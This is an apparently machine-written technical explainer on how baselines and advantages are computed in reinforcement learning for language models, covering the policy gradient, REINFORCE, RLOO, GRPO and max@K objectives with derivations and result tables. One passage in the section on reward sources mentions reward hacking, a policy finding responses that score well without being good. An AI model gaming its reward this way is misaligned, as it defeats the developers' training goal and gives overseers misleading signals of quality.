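# Baselines and advantage estimation in preference learning from multiple sampled responses per prompt

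## How scored responses become a training signal

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far, and it produces a response by sampling one token at a time from those probabilities. Developers first train the model to imitate a large amount of text. Most then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, each response gets a score, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. In this setting, researchers call the model the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and call the score the reward. When the scores represent what people prefer, this is a form of preference learning, and the best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

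A reward means little without a baseline, a number to compare it with. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the example of a response that scores 0.7, which could be a fine attempt at a hard question or a poor attempt at an easy one. The advantage is the reward minus the baseline, and its sign determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. Many current methods compute the baseline by sampling several responses to the same prompt and averaging their rewards. According to the guide, the choice of baseline accounts for most of the difference between algorithms.

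### One training step

Given a single mathematics problem, for example, the training program samples a group of G responses from the policy. A checker assigns a reward to each finished response. The program averages the G rewards and subtracts that average, called the group-mean baseline, from each reward to get G advantages. It then changes the policy's parameters to raise the log-probability the policy assigns to each response with a positive advantage and lower it for each response with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. In the simplest version, the program then discards the responses and samples new ones from the updated policy.

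*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a group of five responses, three correct with a reward of 1 and two wrong with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.6, so each correct response has an advantage of +0.4 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one response had been correct, the mean would have been 0.2 and that response's advantage +0.8, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) points out that advantages always sum to zero with a group-mean baseline, as in both of these cases. The update therefore consists entirely of contrasts between responses to the same prompt.

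In practice, training runs do this for many prompts at once. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on an Nvidia model, lists 16 responses per prompt and a global batch size of 8,192.

When a response has a positive advantage, its own contribution to the update pushes its log-probability up. But all responses share the same parameters, so a response with a small positive advantage can still become less likely after the step if the other responses' contributions outweigh its own.

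### Where the rewards come from

The oldest of the common sources is a reward model. People choose which of two responses to a prompt they prefer, and a separate neural network learns from many such comparisons to score a single response. The comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave the model's predicted preferences unchanged. Because the zero point is arbitrary, the sign of a raw score carries no information, and some baseline is nearly necessary.

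A second source is a judge, usually another language model that grades the response against written criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $c_k$ a criterion, $s$ the judge's score on that criterion and $w_k$ its weight. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, is a concrete case. Its judge gives each criterion a whole number from 0 to 4, the program rescales these to lie between 0 and 1, and their weighted mean becomes the largest part of the reward, next to smaller parts for format, citations and tool use. The criteria can be particular to one prompt, as here, or a fixed list of principles for all prompts, as in the method known as constitutional AI.

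Mathematics and programming allow a third source, an automatic checker, which usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Researchers call this score a verifiable reward. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a rule-based program cleans up the final answer to a math problem and uses an algebra library to compare it with a reference answer. For code, the system runs the generated program against test cases.

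Each source of rewards has weaknesses. A policy under heavy training tends to find responses that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero because it had found that a neural reward model might be hacked in large-scale training. Rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they make the result depend strongly on the quality of the judge. Developers still combine these sources. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how Nvidia trained an earlier model on "verifiable rewards" in 21 environments, including chat, safety and an instruction-following task scored with rubrics, and then used RLHF in a separate stage. Developers evidently use "verifiable" more loosely than its definition allows.

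Baselines are computed the same way for all three sources, but the rewards differ. A checker produces only two values, so responses in a group often tie, while a reward model produces continuous scores that are rarely exactly equal. A finding from mathematics problems therefore may not carry over to chat.

### The policy gradient

The rule behind the update comes from a short calculation. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R(x,y)$ for the reward. For one prompt, the goal is to maximise the expected reward

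$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y).$$

The reward of a given response does not depend on $\theta$, so differentiation touches only the probabilities. Since $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, one can replace $\nabla\pi$ by $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ and get

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

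This is the policy gradient. The vector $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the log-probability gradient, the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely. (Papers often call it "the score", which is easy to confuse with the scores given to responses.) Nobody can sum over all possible responses, but the right-hand side is an average over responses from the policy, so a program can estimate it by sampling. The program draws a response, multiplies the response's log-probability gradient by its reward, and moves the parameters a little in the resulting direction. The calculation never differentiates the reward, so the reward can come from a unit test as well as from a neural network.

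With a group of G responses and a baseline $b_i$ for each, the estimate becomes

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(R(x,y_i)-b_i\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and this formula multiplies the entire sum by the advantage, so every token receives the same advantage. Mishra and colleagues consider this a serious weakness because, in a long solution that succeeds through one good step, training reinforces that step and the filler around it equally. A learned critic, a second network that predicts the expected reward from a partial response, can in principle assign different advantages to different tokens, but it must also be trained.

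### What a baseline changes

Subtracting $b$ from the reward looks as if it should alter the gradient. It does not, on average, as long as $b$ is independent of the sampled response. The term that the baseline adds to the expected update is, up to its sign,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

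$$=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one whatever the parameters are. If responses are sampled from the policy and each is pushed with equal strength, the pushes therefore cancel on average.

The independence condition allows the baseline to depend on the prompt, on rewards from earlier in training, and on the rewards of the other responses in the group, because the program draws those independently. The baseline may not depend on the response it applies to. If each response's baseline were its own reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would never change. The group mean violates the condition mildly, since a response's own reward is one of the G numbers in the average. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that this only multiplies the expected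 update by (G−1)/G. The leave-one-out baseline, which averages the other G−1 rewards, avoids this shrinkage.

A baseline leaves the average update unchanged, but without one the individual gradient estimates can vary widely. Suppose a policy chooses response A or B with probability 1/2 each, and the reward is 11 for A and 10 for B. The policy stores one adjustable number for each response, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to A's logit is +1/2 when the policy samples A and −1/2 when it samples B. Without a baseline, the estimate is 11 × 1/2 = 5.5 half the time and 10 × (−1/2) = −5 the other half. The mean is 0.25, which is the correct gradient, but the variance is about 27.6. The standard deviation is 5.25, or 21 times the mean, so reducing the standard error to the size of the mean would take an average over 441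 independent samples.

Now subtract 10.5. Sampling A gives 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25, and sampling B gives −0.5 × (−1/2) = 0.25. Every sample yields the exact gradient. Other baselines fall in between or do worse:

| Baseline | Estimate if A | Estimate if B | Mean | Variance | Effect on the sampled response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 27.56 | A up, B up |
| 10 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | A up, B unchanged |
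| 10.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | A up, B down |
| 12 | −0.5 | +1 | 0.25 | 0.56 | A down, B down |
| 21 | −5 | +5.5 | 0.25 | 27.56 | A down, B down |

The columns show separate properties, and arguments about baselines often go wrong by conflating them. Bias is the error in the expected update, and it is zero for every baseline in the table. Variance measures how far single estimates scatter around that expectation. Neither determines which sampled responses the update pushes up or down. Baselines of 0 and 21 give estimates with the same mean and variance, but a baseline of 0 encourages whatever the policy happens to produce and a baseline of 21 discourages it, which can affect what the policy ends up learning.

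The variance is exactly zero in this example only because the two responses have opposite gradients of equal length. With thousands of possible responses, a baseline removes only the noise that comes from the general level of the rewards. The program also has to estimate the mean reward from the group, which introduces some error.

In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) introduced REINFORCE, the family of updates in which the parameter change is a learning rate times (reward minus baseline) times the log-probability gradient. Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward for any baseline that meets the independence condition. The paper also discusses a unit with two possible outputs, much like the policy above. If both rewards are positive and there is no baseline, training resembles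 a random walk with a drift toward the better output, and it sometimes ends at the worse one. The figures above make this plausible. With a step size of 0.1 applied to both logits and no baseline, a single sample of B cuts the probability of A from 50% to about 27%, while a sample of A raises it to about 75%. With a baseline of 10.5, either sample raises the probability of A to about 51%.

Williams observed that any baseline between the two rewards moves the unit toward the better output every time, but conceded that the theorem gives no basis for choosing among baselines. One basis is the variance of the gradient estimate. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, recognised the baseline as a control variate, a general statistical device that reduces the noise in an estimated average by subtracting a correlated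 quantity whose own average is known. The term that a baseline subtracts has an average of zero, as the proof showed. They found that the extra variance from any baseline is a weighted squared distance from the best one. In the two-response example, this extra variance is $(b-10.5)^2/4$, and the best baseline is the mean reward. Greensmith and colleagues showed that the mean reward is not the best baseline in general, though they studied a controller acting in a partly observed environment, long before anyone trained language models this way.

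### Responses from an older or different policy

So far the responses have been on-policy, meaning that they come from the same policy that the program is updating. Much of the data in large systems is off-policy, meaning that an older or slightly different policy produced it. This happens when the program uses one batch for several updates or continues generating responses during training. Even when the parameters are identical, the software that generates responses and the separate software that computes gradients can assign different probabilities to the same token, as Han and Hu note. The standard correction multiplies each contribution by an importance ratio, which is the probability of the response under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. For a whole response, this ratio is a product over tokens and can become extreme. A discrepancy of 1%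 per token, always in the same direction, grows to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. Many methods therefore apply a separate ratio to each token, which is more stable numerically but only approximates the true objective. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses two ratios, one between the current policy and the policy before the training step, and one for the disagreement between the training and generation software.

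Developers also limit the ratio. Truncation caps it at a maximum. Clipping, in the form that the method Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) made standard, replaces the product of ratio $w$ and advantage $A$ by

$$\min\big(wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where clip forces $w$ into the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more than $1+\epsilon$ times as likely as it was when sampled, the expression is constant and the token stops contributing to the gradient. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its ratio drops below $1-\epsilon$.

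Limits of this kind break the proof that a baseline changes only the noise of the update and not its average, because the baseline's contribution cancels to zero only with the full ratio. Suppose the samples of A and B come from an older policy that chose A a quarter of the time, while the current policy chooses it half the time. The ratios are 2 for A and 2/3 for B, and the expected update to A's logit is still 0.25, with or without a baseline. If the ratio is capped at 1.5, the expected update without a baseline becomes −0.44, which pushes the policy toward the worse response. Adding a baseline of 10.5 reverses the direction, giving an expected update of +0.22.

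## Leave-one-out baselines: RLOO

In REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), the baseline for a response is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If the G responses have rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the update for the prompt is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

This baseline meets the independence condition exactly, so the expected update equals the policy gradient. The method needs no critic, and each response serves both as a training example and as part of the baseline for the others.

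With two responses, RLOO becomes a pairwise comparison. The advantages are $R_1-R_2$ and $R_2-R_1$, so the update is $\tfrac12(R_1-R_2)$ times the difference between the two log-probability gradients. This update makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely, in proportion to the gap between their rewards.

### From route planning to human preferences

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, tried the idea on the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. Their network took in a map of 20 cities and produced a tour one city at a time, much as a language model produces tokens. The usual practice was to sample one tour per map and take the baseline from elsewhere, such as the average over a batch of different maps. Sampling several tours per map provided a baseline specific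 to that map, and the network had to encode each map only once. They found that this approach needed less data to reach the same performance.

*Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) credits the baseline to a 2016 paper by Andriy Mnih and Danilo Rezende. Both of the Kool papers also consider drawing tours without repeats, to avoid wasting samples on duplicates. The draws are then no longer independent, because no tour can be drawn twice, and the plain average of the other samples is no longer a valid baseline. The researchers had to add correction weights to keep the estimate unbiased.

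Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought RLOO to training on human preferences. The standard method at the time was PPO with a learned critic, which can require four models in memory at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the critic and the reward model. They argued that the gradient noise a critic is meant to reduce is severe when a policy starts from random parameters but hardly arises here, because a pretrained language model already concentrates probability on a few tokens. In one of their models, after the first token of a response, the most likely next token held about 60% of the probability and the top 16 held over 90%. Their PPO runs reached lower rewards with settings that relied more on the critic's predictions to reduce variance. They also saw no need to score partial responses, because the reward model scores only finished ones.

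The experiments used Pythia-6.9B on summaries of Reddit posts, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. The reward came from a reward model trained on human comparisons, minus a penalty for diverging from the starting policy. GPT-4 compared the trained models' outputs on 1,000 test prompts with reference summaries or with the replies people preferred. The methods compared included PPO; Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses; and RAFT, which samples a group of responses and trains only on the highest-scoring one. The table gives win rates in percent.

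| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, G = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, G = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, G = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT, G = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10 to 32 points, but the largest gap probably reflects one bad PPO run more than a difference between the algorithms. In the Llama dialogue experiment, PPO's replies averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model gave one short sentence about soreness or injury, while the RLOO model also explained the cause and advised stretching gradually. GPT-4 was prompted to choose the more helpful response, so such short replies hurt PPO's results. Tuning also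 slightly favored RLOO, with three learning rates tried against two for PPO.

RLOO's lead over DPO on Llama is only 2.2 points, and with 1,000 prompts each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The comparison with RAFT is better controlled, because both methods used the same reward model and the same number of samples. RLOO beat RAFT in every such pairing, and when the researchers added heavy noise to the rewards, RAFT's reward fell much further than RLOO's. RAFT depends on correctly picking the best response, whereas RLOO uses all of them.

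The row most relevant to the choice of baseline is REINFORCE with a moving average of past rewards, a baseline that ignores how hard the current prompt is. RLOO with two responses per prompt improved on it by 3.5 to 9.7 points, but it also sampled twice as many responses. Going from two responses to four raised RLOO's average win rate across the three columns only from 61.3 to 61.9.

These results date from a time of 7-billion-parameter models and replies a few dozen tokens long, and no human judges checked them. Language-model training has since moved largely to methods without a critic. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) describe this shift in *LE CRITIQUE*, a paper from Mistral AI, and note that critic-free methods often outperform methods whose critic is poorly fitted. Poor fitting may therefore explain part of PPO's deficit in 2024. They aim to build better critics, so they do not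 consider the question settled.

### Is the group mean biased?

Later work has also clarified how RLOO relates to the simpler group-mean baseline, and the relation takes one line of algebra. Let $\bar R$ be the mean of all G rewards. The other G−1 rewards then sum to $G\bar R-R_i$, and the leave-one-out advantage is

$$R_i-\frac{G\bar R-R_i}{G-1}=\frac{(G-1)R_i-G\bar R+R_i}{G-1}=\frac{G}{G-1}\,\big(R_i-\bar R\big).$$

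The leave-one-out advantage is the group-mean advantage times G/(G−1), where G is the number of responses sampled per prompt. For example, if four responses have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the group mean is 0.25, so the correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. With leave-one-out, the correct response has a baseline of 0 and gets an advantage of 1. Each wrong response has a baseline of 1/3, the average of 1, 0 and 0, and gets −1/3. Each advantage is 4/3 times its group-mean value, which matches G/(G−1) for G = 4.

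Writers nevertheless tend to present the two baselines as different in kind. *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)*, a page in the manual of the training library Swift, lists how the baseline is constructed first among the core differences between RLOO and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the best-known method with a group-mean baseline. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) write that the group mean biases the gradient estimator because the mean depends on the response's own reward.

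The group-mean baseline is biased in the statistical sense, and with four responses the expected update is three quarters of the true gradient. This bias does not make training drift toward the wrong responses. The advantages under the two baselines differ by the same constant factor in every group, not just on average, so both baselines encourage and discourage the same responses and move the parameters in the same direction. When G is 4, raising the learning rate for the group-mean update by a third makes the two updates identical. Venkatraman and colleagues call the group mean "technically" biased but note that the constant factor makes this harmless. Han and Hu likewise call Dr. GRPO, a revision of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, "practically equivalent" to RLOO.

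The factor matters when it varies between prompts. If a program discards some responses and leaves two for one prompt and sixteen for another, the group mean shrinks the expected update by half for the first prompt and by about 6% for the second, so the first prompt loses influence for no good reason. The factor also matters when the loss includes a penalty as a separate term, because shrinking the reward term gives the penalty more relative weight. Leave-one-out is safer in both situations and requires no extra computation. It does not remove the bias caused by clipped importance ratios, and it is not relevant to a separate claim of bias that concerns only groups with mixed rewards.

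### How large a group?

The leave-one-out baseline estimates the policy's mean reward on the prompt, and the estimate is poor when the group is small. If the rewards have variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $G-1$ of them has variance $\sigma^2/(G-1)$. The advantage subtracts this average from the response's own reward, so its variance is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/(G-1) = \sigma^2 G/(G-1)$, compared with $\sigma^2$ if the true mean were available. The table assumes a checker that gives 0 or 1 and a success rate of one half, so $\sigma$ is 0.5.

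| G | Standard deviation of the leave-one-out baseline | Variance of the advantage, relative to a known mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 1.07 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 1.02 |

Most of the benefit arrives by eight or sixteen responses. The extra noise in the whole update falls faster still, because the program also averages over the group. For a single parameter, the variance of the RLOO estimate is

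$$\frac{V}{G}+\frac{\sigma^2F+g^2}{G(G-1)},$$

where $g$ is the true gradient, $F$ is the average squared log-probability gradient, and $V$ is the variance that one response would contribute if the true mean reward served as the baseline. The second term is the price of estimating the baseline, and it shrinks roughly with the square of G. In the earlier example with rewards of 11 and 10, the ideal baseline of 10.5 left no variance at all. RLOO with two responses gives an update of 0.5 when the responses differ and 0 when they match, a variance of 0.0625. With four responses the variance is about 0.01. Averaging two responses without any baseline would leave 13.8.

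Sampling for RLOO takes a lot of compute, however, because the policy must generate G complete responses per prompt. With a fixed budget, a larger group means fewer prompts in each batch. Long responses make this worse, because a group isn't complete until its slowest response is finished. Venkatraman and colleagues note that in systems that keep generating during training, this wait also makes the data more off-policy.

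*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier alternative, samples a response and subtracts from its reward the reward of the greedy response, which the policy produces by taking the most probable token at every step. The greedy response serves only as a baseline in the update. *SPPO* (2026) still ran ReMax as a comparison on reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

### When only the best of K responses counts

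RLOO assumes that each response's reward does not depend on the other responses. That assumption fails when the goal is to maximise the best reward among several attempts. Researchers often evaluate reasoning models by pass@K, the probability that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. Max@K, the expected highest reward among K responses, generalises pass@K to rewards of any size. A developer who plans to sample many solutions and keep one that passes a test may want to train for pass@K directly, since a policy that always tries the same approach gains little from extra attempts.

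The policy gradient for max@K multiplies the log-probability gradients of all K responses by the highest reward among them. For response $k$, the highest reward among the other K−1 responses is a valid baseline, because it does not depend on $y_k$. Subtracting it leaves

$$\max_j R_j-\max_{j\neq k}R_j=\big(R_k-\max_{j\neq k}R_j\big)_+,$$

where the subscript plus sign means that negative values become zero. A response earns credit only for the amount by which it beats all the others. When the group has more than K members, the program averages this quantity over every possible choice of K−1 competitors to get an improvement score $s_i$ for each response. Pass@K Policy Optimization (PKPO), a method that Christian Walder and Deep Tejas Karkhanis published in 2025, uses scores of this kind as advantages.

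The resulting gradient estimate is unbiased, but the scores are never negative, so no response is actively discouraged. Takashiro and colleagues show why subtracting from each score the average score of the other responses, as RLOO does with rewards, fails as a remedy. The program measured response $j$ against response $i$, among others, so $s_j$ depends on the reward of response $i$. The average of the other scores therefore still contains information about the response it is supposed to leave out.

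The solution is a leave-two-out baseline. To compute the baseline for response $i$, the algorithm removes $i$ from the group, recomputes the improvement score of every other response $j$ against the responses other than $i$ and $j$, and averages these scores. The baseline is independent of response $i$, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased, and the resulting advantages sum to zero in every group. The method requires $K \le G-1$, and the number of operations grows with the square of $G$, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to generate text.

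The table shows the advantages for a group of four responses with K = 2 and rewards of 0 or 1. Each cell lists the advantage of a correct response first, then that of a wrong one.

| Correct responses in the group | Improvement score alone | Minus leave-one-out average | Minus leave-two-out average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −1/3 | 1, −1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3, 0 | 4/9, −4/9 | 1/3, −1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3, 0 | 1/9, −1/3 | 0, 0 |

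The bottom row is the clearest example. Three of the four responses are correct, so every pair contains a correct one, and would still do so if any single response were removed. No response affects the best of two, so the advantage should be zero, but the leave-one-out version still gives nonzero advantages.

This error varies with the difficulty of the prompt, unlike the harmless factor for the group mean. With groups of four, the leave-one-out version makes the expected update 1.04 times as large as it should be at a success rate of 10%, 1.33 times at 50% and 4 times at 90%. Training would give too much weight to prompts that the policy already solves, which defeats much of the purpose of max@K. Changing the learning rate cannot correct this, and with more than two possible rewards, the direction of the update can also be wrong.

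Takashiro and colleagues also found a simpler form of their advantage, $u_i-v_i$, where $u_i$ is the average best-of-K reward over all size-K subsets of the group that contain response $i$, and $v_i$ is the average over those that do not. When K = 1, this is the RLOO advantage. Subtracting the average over all size-K subsets from $u_i$, instead of $v_i$, only multiplies the advantage by (G−K)/G, which becomes the same (G−1)/G factor as in RLOO when K = 1. A plain average therefore still works as a baseline for max@K, provided that it is subtracted from $u_i$ and not from the improvement score. Two other methods from 2025 do this, apart from constant factors and a division by the standard deviation.

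### Experiments with leave-two-out

Takashiro and colleagues first checked the theory on artificial problems with 10 to 1,000 possible actions, where they could calculate the true gradient. They used groups of eight with K = 2 and averaged up to a million gradient estimates. The error kept shrinking toward zero for the plain improvement scores and for the leave-two-out version, but levelled off for leave-one-out. Leave-two-out also reduced the variance, and did so more as the number of actions grew. In very small problems, however, it can raise the variance. In the four-response example above, the variance rises from about 0.01 to 0.04 if the policy has only one correct and one wrong answer, each with probability one half. The larger problems are a better guide to language models, which have a vast number of possible responses.

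The second test was a maze with a tempting shortcut. The policy chose between two actions at each of up to 1,000 steps. One action was correct in 75% of the positions, and a wrong choice soon ended the run. Ordinary REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline drifted toward a default of picking that action more than 90% of the time. Policies trained on the improvement scores kept that default near 75%, and adding the leave-two-out baseline gave the highest returns at every group size from 5 to 32. Much of the difference from REINFORCE comes from the changed objective, so only the comparison with the plain improvement scores isolates the effect of the leave-two-out baseline.

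The same caution applies to the language-model experiments. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with eight responses per prompt, K = 2, and rewards from an automatic checker. They call the leave-two-out method MaxPO. PKPO is the same method without the added baseline, while GRPO optimizes ordinary expected reward. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with 1 and with 256 attempts, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

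| Method | Qwen, 1 attempt | Qwen, 256 attempts | Llama, 1 attempt | Llama, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.7 | 69.3 | 22.4 | 62.1 |
| PKPO | 37.2 | 70.6 | 20.1 | 63.5 |
| MaxPO | 39.9 | 74.3 | 21.8 | 65.0 |

With 256 attempts, the baseline added 3.7 points over PKPO for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama. The paper's headline figures of 5.2% and 2.4% are relative improvements. MaxPO outperformed PKPO on all five benchmarks with Qwen and on four of five with Llama. It also recovered most of the single-attempt accuracy that PKPO had lost. In three Llama runs, an approximate measure of gradient variance, based on the optimizer's running averages, was 77.4% lower for MaxPO than for PKPO at the end of training. This fits the explanation that the baseline helps by removing noise.

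GRPO remained slightly better for a single attempt, but MaxPO overtook it at two attempts with Qwen and at four with Llama. Raising K from 2 to 4 in training lowered single-attempt accuracy further but improved results at 256 attempts, so the right K depends on how many answers the developer can sample and check once the model is in use.

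## Dividing by the spread of the group: GRPO and its revisions

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) starts from the group-mean baseline and then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For response $i$ in a group of G responses with mean reward $\bar R$, the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\bar R)^2}.$$

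*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, introduced GRPO as a variant of PPO that needs no critic. The report justifies using the group mean as the baseline on the grounds that a critic takes up memory and that reward models are trained on comparisons between answers to the same question. It gives no reason for dividing by the group's spread where it introduces that step.

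*DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from neural reward models, whereas most later work pairs GRPO with automatic checkers. The reward models were trained on labels of correct and incorrect answers and produced graded scores. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses to each question. One version of the method scored only the finished response. Another scored every reasoning step, normalized all the step scores in the group together, and gave each token the sum of the normalized scores from its step onward. Training raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The experiments compared GRPO with other methods but not with a version that skips the division, so they cannot show how much the division contributed.

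Dividing every advantage in a group by the same positive number changes the prompt's weight relative to the other prompts in the batch, but not the sign of any advantage or the direction of that prompt's update. How much the weight changes depends on the kind of reward.

### Prompt weights with 0/1 rewards

If a checker marks k of the G responses correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. The table shows the effect on groups of eight.

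| Correct responses | Standard deviation | Advantages before division (correct, wrong) | Advantages after division (correct, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +0.875, −0.125 | +2.65, −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +0.75, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +0.5, −0.5 | +1, −1 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.125, −0.875 | +0.38, −2.65 |

In a group of eight responses, dividing by the standard deviation doubles the advantages if the group is evenly split and triples them if it has a single correct or a single wrong response. Lopsided groups therefore gain about 50% in weight relative to even ones. The difference can be greater in larger groups, since one correct response in 64 gives a standard deviation of 0.12 and a multiplier of 8.

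These multipliers change the quantity that training maximises. With 0/1 rewards, the expected reward on a prompt is the success rate p, so the undivided update follows $\nabla p$. In a large group the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and dividing by it gives

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

The equality follows from the chain rule, because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with respect to p is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) derived this result, which means that GRPO approximately maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts instead of the average of p. On this scale, raising one prompt's success rate from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%, counts about four times as much as raising another's from 50% to 51%. Under the undivided update, all three gains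 count equally.

Davis and Recht fit other methods into the same scheme. Training only on the correct responses in each group, with equal total weight per prompt, approximately maximises $\log p$. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives an objective close to the log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. They see no reason to prefer any of these to plain $p$. A model flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would maximise all of them at once, so the choice affects the path of training and the trade-offs between prompts that depend on the same parameters.

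In practice, though, groups are small, which weakens the effect considerably. For a group of any size, the expected GRPO update on a prompt is still $\nabla p$ times a factor, and the table gives this factor for three success rates.

| Success rate | Factor, very large group | Factor, G = 64 | Factor, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.98 | 1.86 |
| 0.125 | 3.0 | 2.97 | 2.26 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 6.74 | 2.61 |

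For very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation gives a prompt with a 1% success rate five times the weight of a prompt with a 50% success rate. With groups of eight, the factor is only 1.4. At a 1% success rate, most groups of eight contain no correct response and contribute nothing. A group with one correct response has a standard deviation of 0.33, far above the 0.10 that the large-group formula gives.

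### Hard prompts or medium prompts?

Descriptions of GRPO's weighting seem to contradict each other. *What Broke & Why* warns that dividing by the group's spread favours prompts whose responses nearly all receive the same reward over prompts with mixed results. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, find that evenly split groups produce the largest updates.

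Their calculation also resolves the conflict. Write $\bar s_+$ for the average log-probability gradient of the correct responses in a group and $\bar s_-$ for that of the wrong ones. Before division, each of the k correct responses has an advantage of (G−k)/G, and each of the G−k wrong ones has −k/G. The undivided update is therefore

$$\frac{1}{G}\Big(k\,\frac{G-k}{G}\,\bar s_+-(G-k)\,\frac{k}{G}\,\bar s_-\Big)=\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)=\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-).$$

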